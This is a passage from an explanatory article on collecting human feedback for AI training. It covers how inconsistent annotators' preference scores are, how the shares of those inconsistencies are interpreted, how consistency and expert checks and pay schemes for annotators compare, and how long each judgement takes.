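| No real preference | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply about a celebrity as a role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
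| Measurement fault | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Real but unsettled preference | 2% | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The shares describe only answers that changed by 15 points or more, so they don't show that 57% of all feedback lacks a preference. The researchers also sorted these answers by their own judgement of what people could plausibly care about. They attribute every inconsistency about generic content, such as greetings, to the lack of a preference, but their definition of that category makes this almost inevitable. Someone who changed their score for "Hello" may have been comparing it with other replies they had just seen.

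Wording also affected people's scores. PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, but people's scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. People's beliefs about the system can also change their answers. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) significantly shifted people's preferences by priming them with different ideas of what an agent could do.

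In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistent answers aren't just random noise, which averaging over enough people would mostly remove.

That shows how much the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts were better. People who score almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who see harm in almost everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

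Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention alone doesn't explain them. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation, so a company can't avoid the problem by recruiting people with particular traits.

Consistency checks can also miss a misunderstood question. An occupant who takes "comfortable" to mean "quiet" may answer the same way every time, while the controller learns about the boiler's noise instead of the temperature.

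### Checking and paying annotators

Companies that buy thousands of judgements need to know whether their annotators are reading the material. To check this, Pavlovic and colleagues included three unmistakable digits and excluded anyone who got one wrong. Checking attention is harder with preferences, because an unusual answer can be sincere.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to check (this team is separate from the Liu and colleagues who tuned exoskeletons). In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the questions carefully and guesses the rest at random. An expert who labels the same questions will agree with the annotator with probability

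(1 + cη) / 2

where c is large when the better option is clear to both of them. Suppose both the careful annotator and the expert pick the generally preferred answer 75% of the time, independently of each other. Then c is 0.25. The expert will agree with a fully careful annotator on 62.5% of questions, and with one who guesses a fifth of the answers on 60%. To tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error either way, the expert would have to check about 4,100 answers.

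The researchers calculate that even under more favourable assumptions, an expert would need to make 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three of four real datasets, because most of the comparisons were close. If an annotator makes 1,000 judgements a week, it might be just as practical for a company to have the expert make those judgements instead.

The alternative is to repeat some questions and see whether the annotator gives the same answer. The chance of a match is

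(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ allows for careful people who waver. If δ is 0.2, the careful annotator matches 90% of the time and the one who guesses a fifth of the answers 82%. About 200 repeated questions are enough to tell them apart, and the company doesn't need an expert.

This works only if the company knows roughly how much careful people waver. In this model, the 76.3% agreement among Yu and colleagues' workers could come equally well from people who never wavered but guessed on almost half of the clips, or from people who judged every clip carefully with a δ of 0.47. If the second explanation were true, a company that assumed the first would penalise honest people for finding the task hard. The check also misses anyone who presses "good" every time. With comparisons, swapping the two options on the repeat would catch people who always choose the one on the left.

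Liu and colleagues also work out how to base pay on the results. A company can offer a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, or pay in proportion to the share of matching answers. They compare both with an ideal in which the company sees exactly how careful each person is. With n checked answers, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Checking four times as many answers therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus.

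The bonus does worse because it mainly motivates people near the threshold. Someone who is almost certain to pass gains little from being more careful. These results assume that annotators weigh pay against effort and choose whatever suits them best. The results don't account for someone who memorises earlier answers to earn more.

### What each answer costs

Giving a score takes only slightly longer than giving a verdict. Yu and colleagues' workers took an average of 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes 22 seconds with verdicts, a difference of 0.17 seconds per clip. These times come from the recruitment platform and include reading the instructions and any breaks. Yu and colleagues did not measure mental effort, so scoring could still be more tiring.

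White and colleagues found that comparisons usually take longer than ratings, because people have to watch two behaviours. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported that naming a price takes only slightly longer than making a plain choice.

Pavlovic and colleagues' annotators had to consider all ten digits for each image. They typically took 14.6 minutes to judge about 70 images, or 12.5 seconds per image. At the reported pay of about £15.65 an hour, each image cost roughly 5p with one annotator and 33p with six. An earlier study used about 50 people per image, which would cost £2.70 at the same rate.

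At nine seconds each, 90 nightly scores would take an occupant less than 14 minutes over a winter. Checking their reliability would take much longer, because the controller can't replay an evening as Yu and colleagues replayed their clips. It would have to wait for similar weather and heat the flat the same way again. Repeating a fifth of the evenings would take up 18 of the 90 nights, during which the controller couldn't try anything new.
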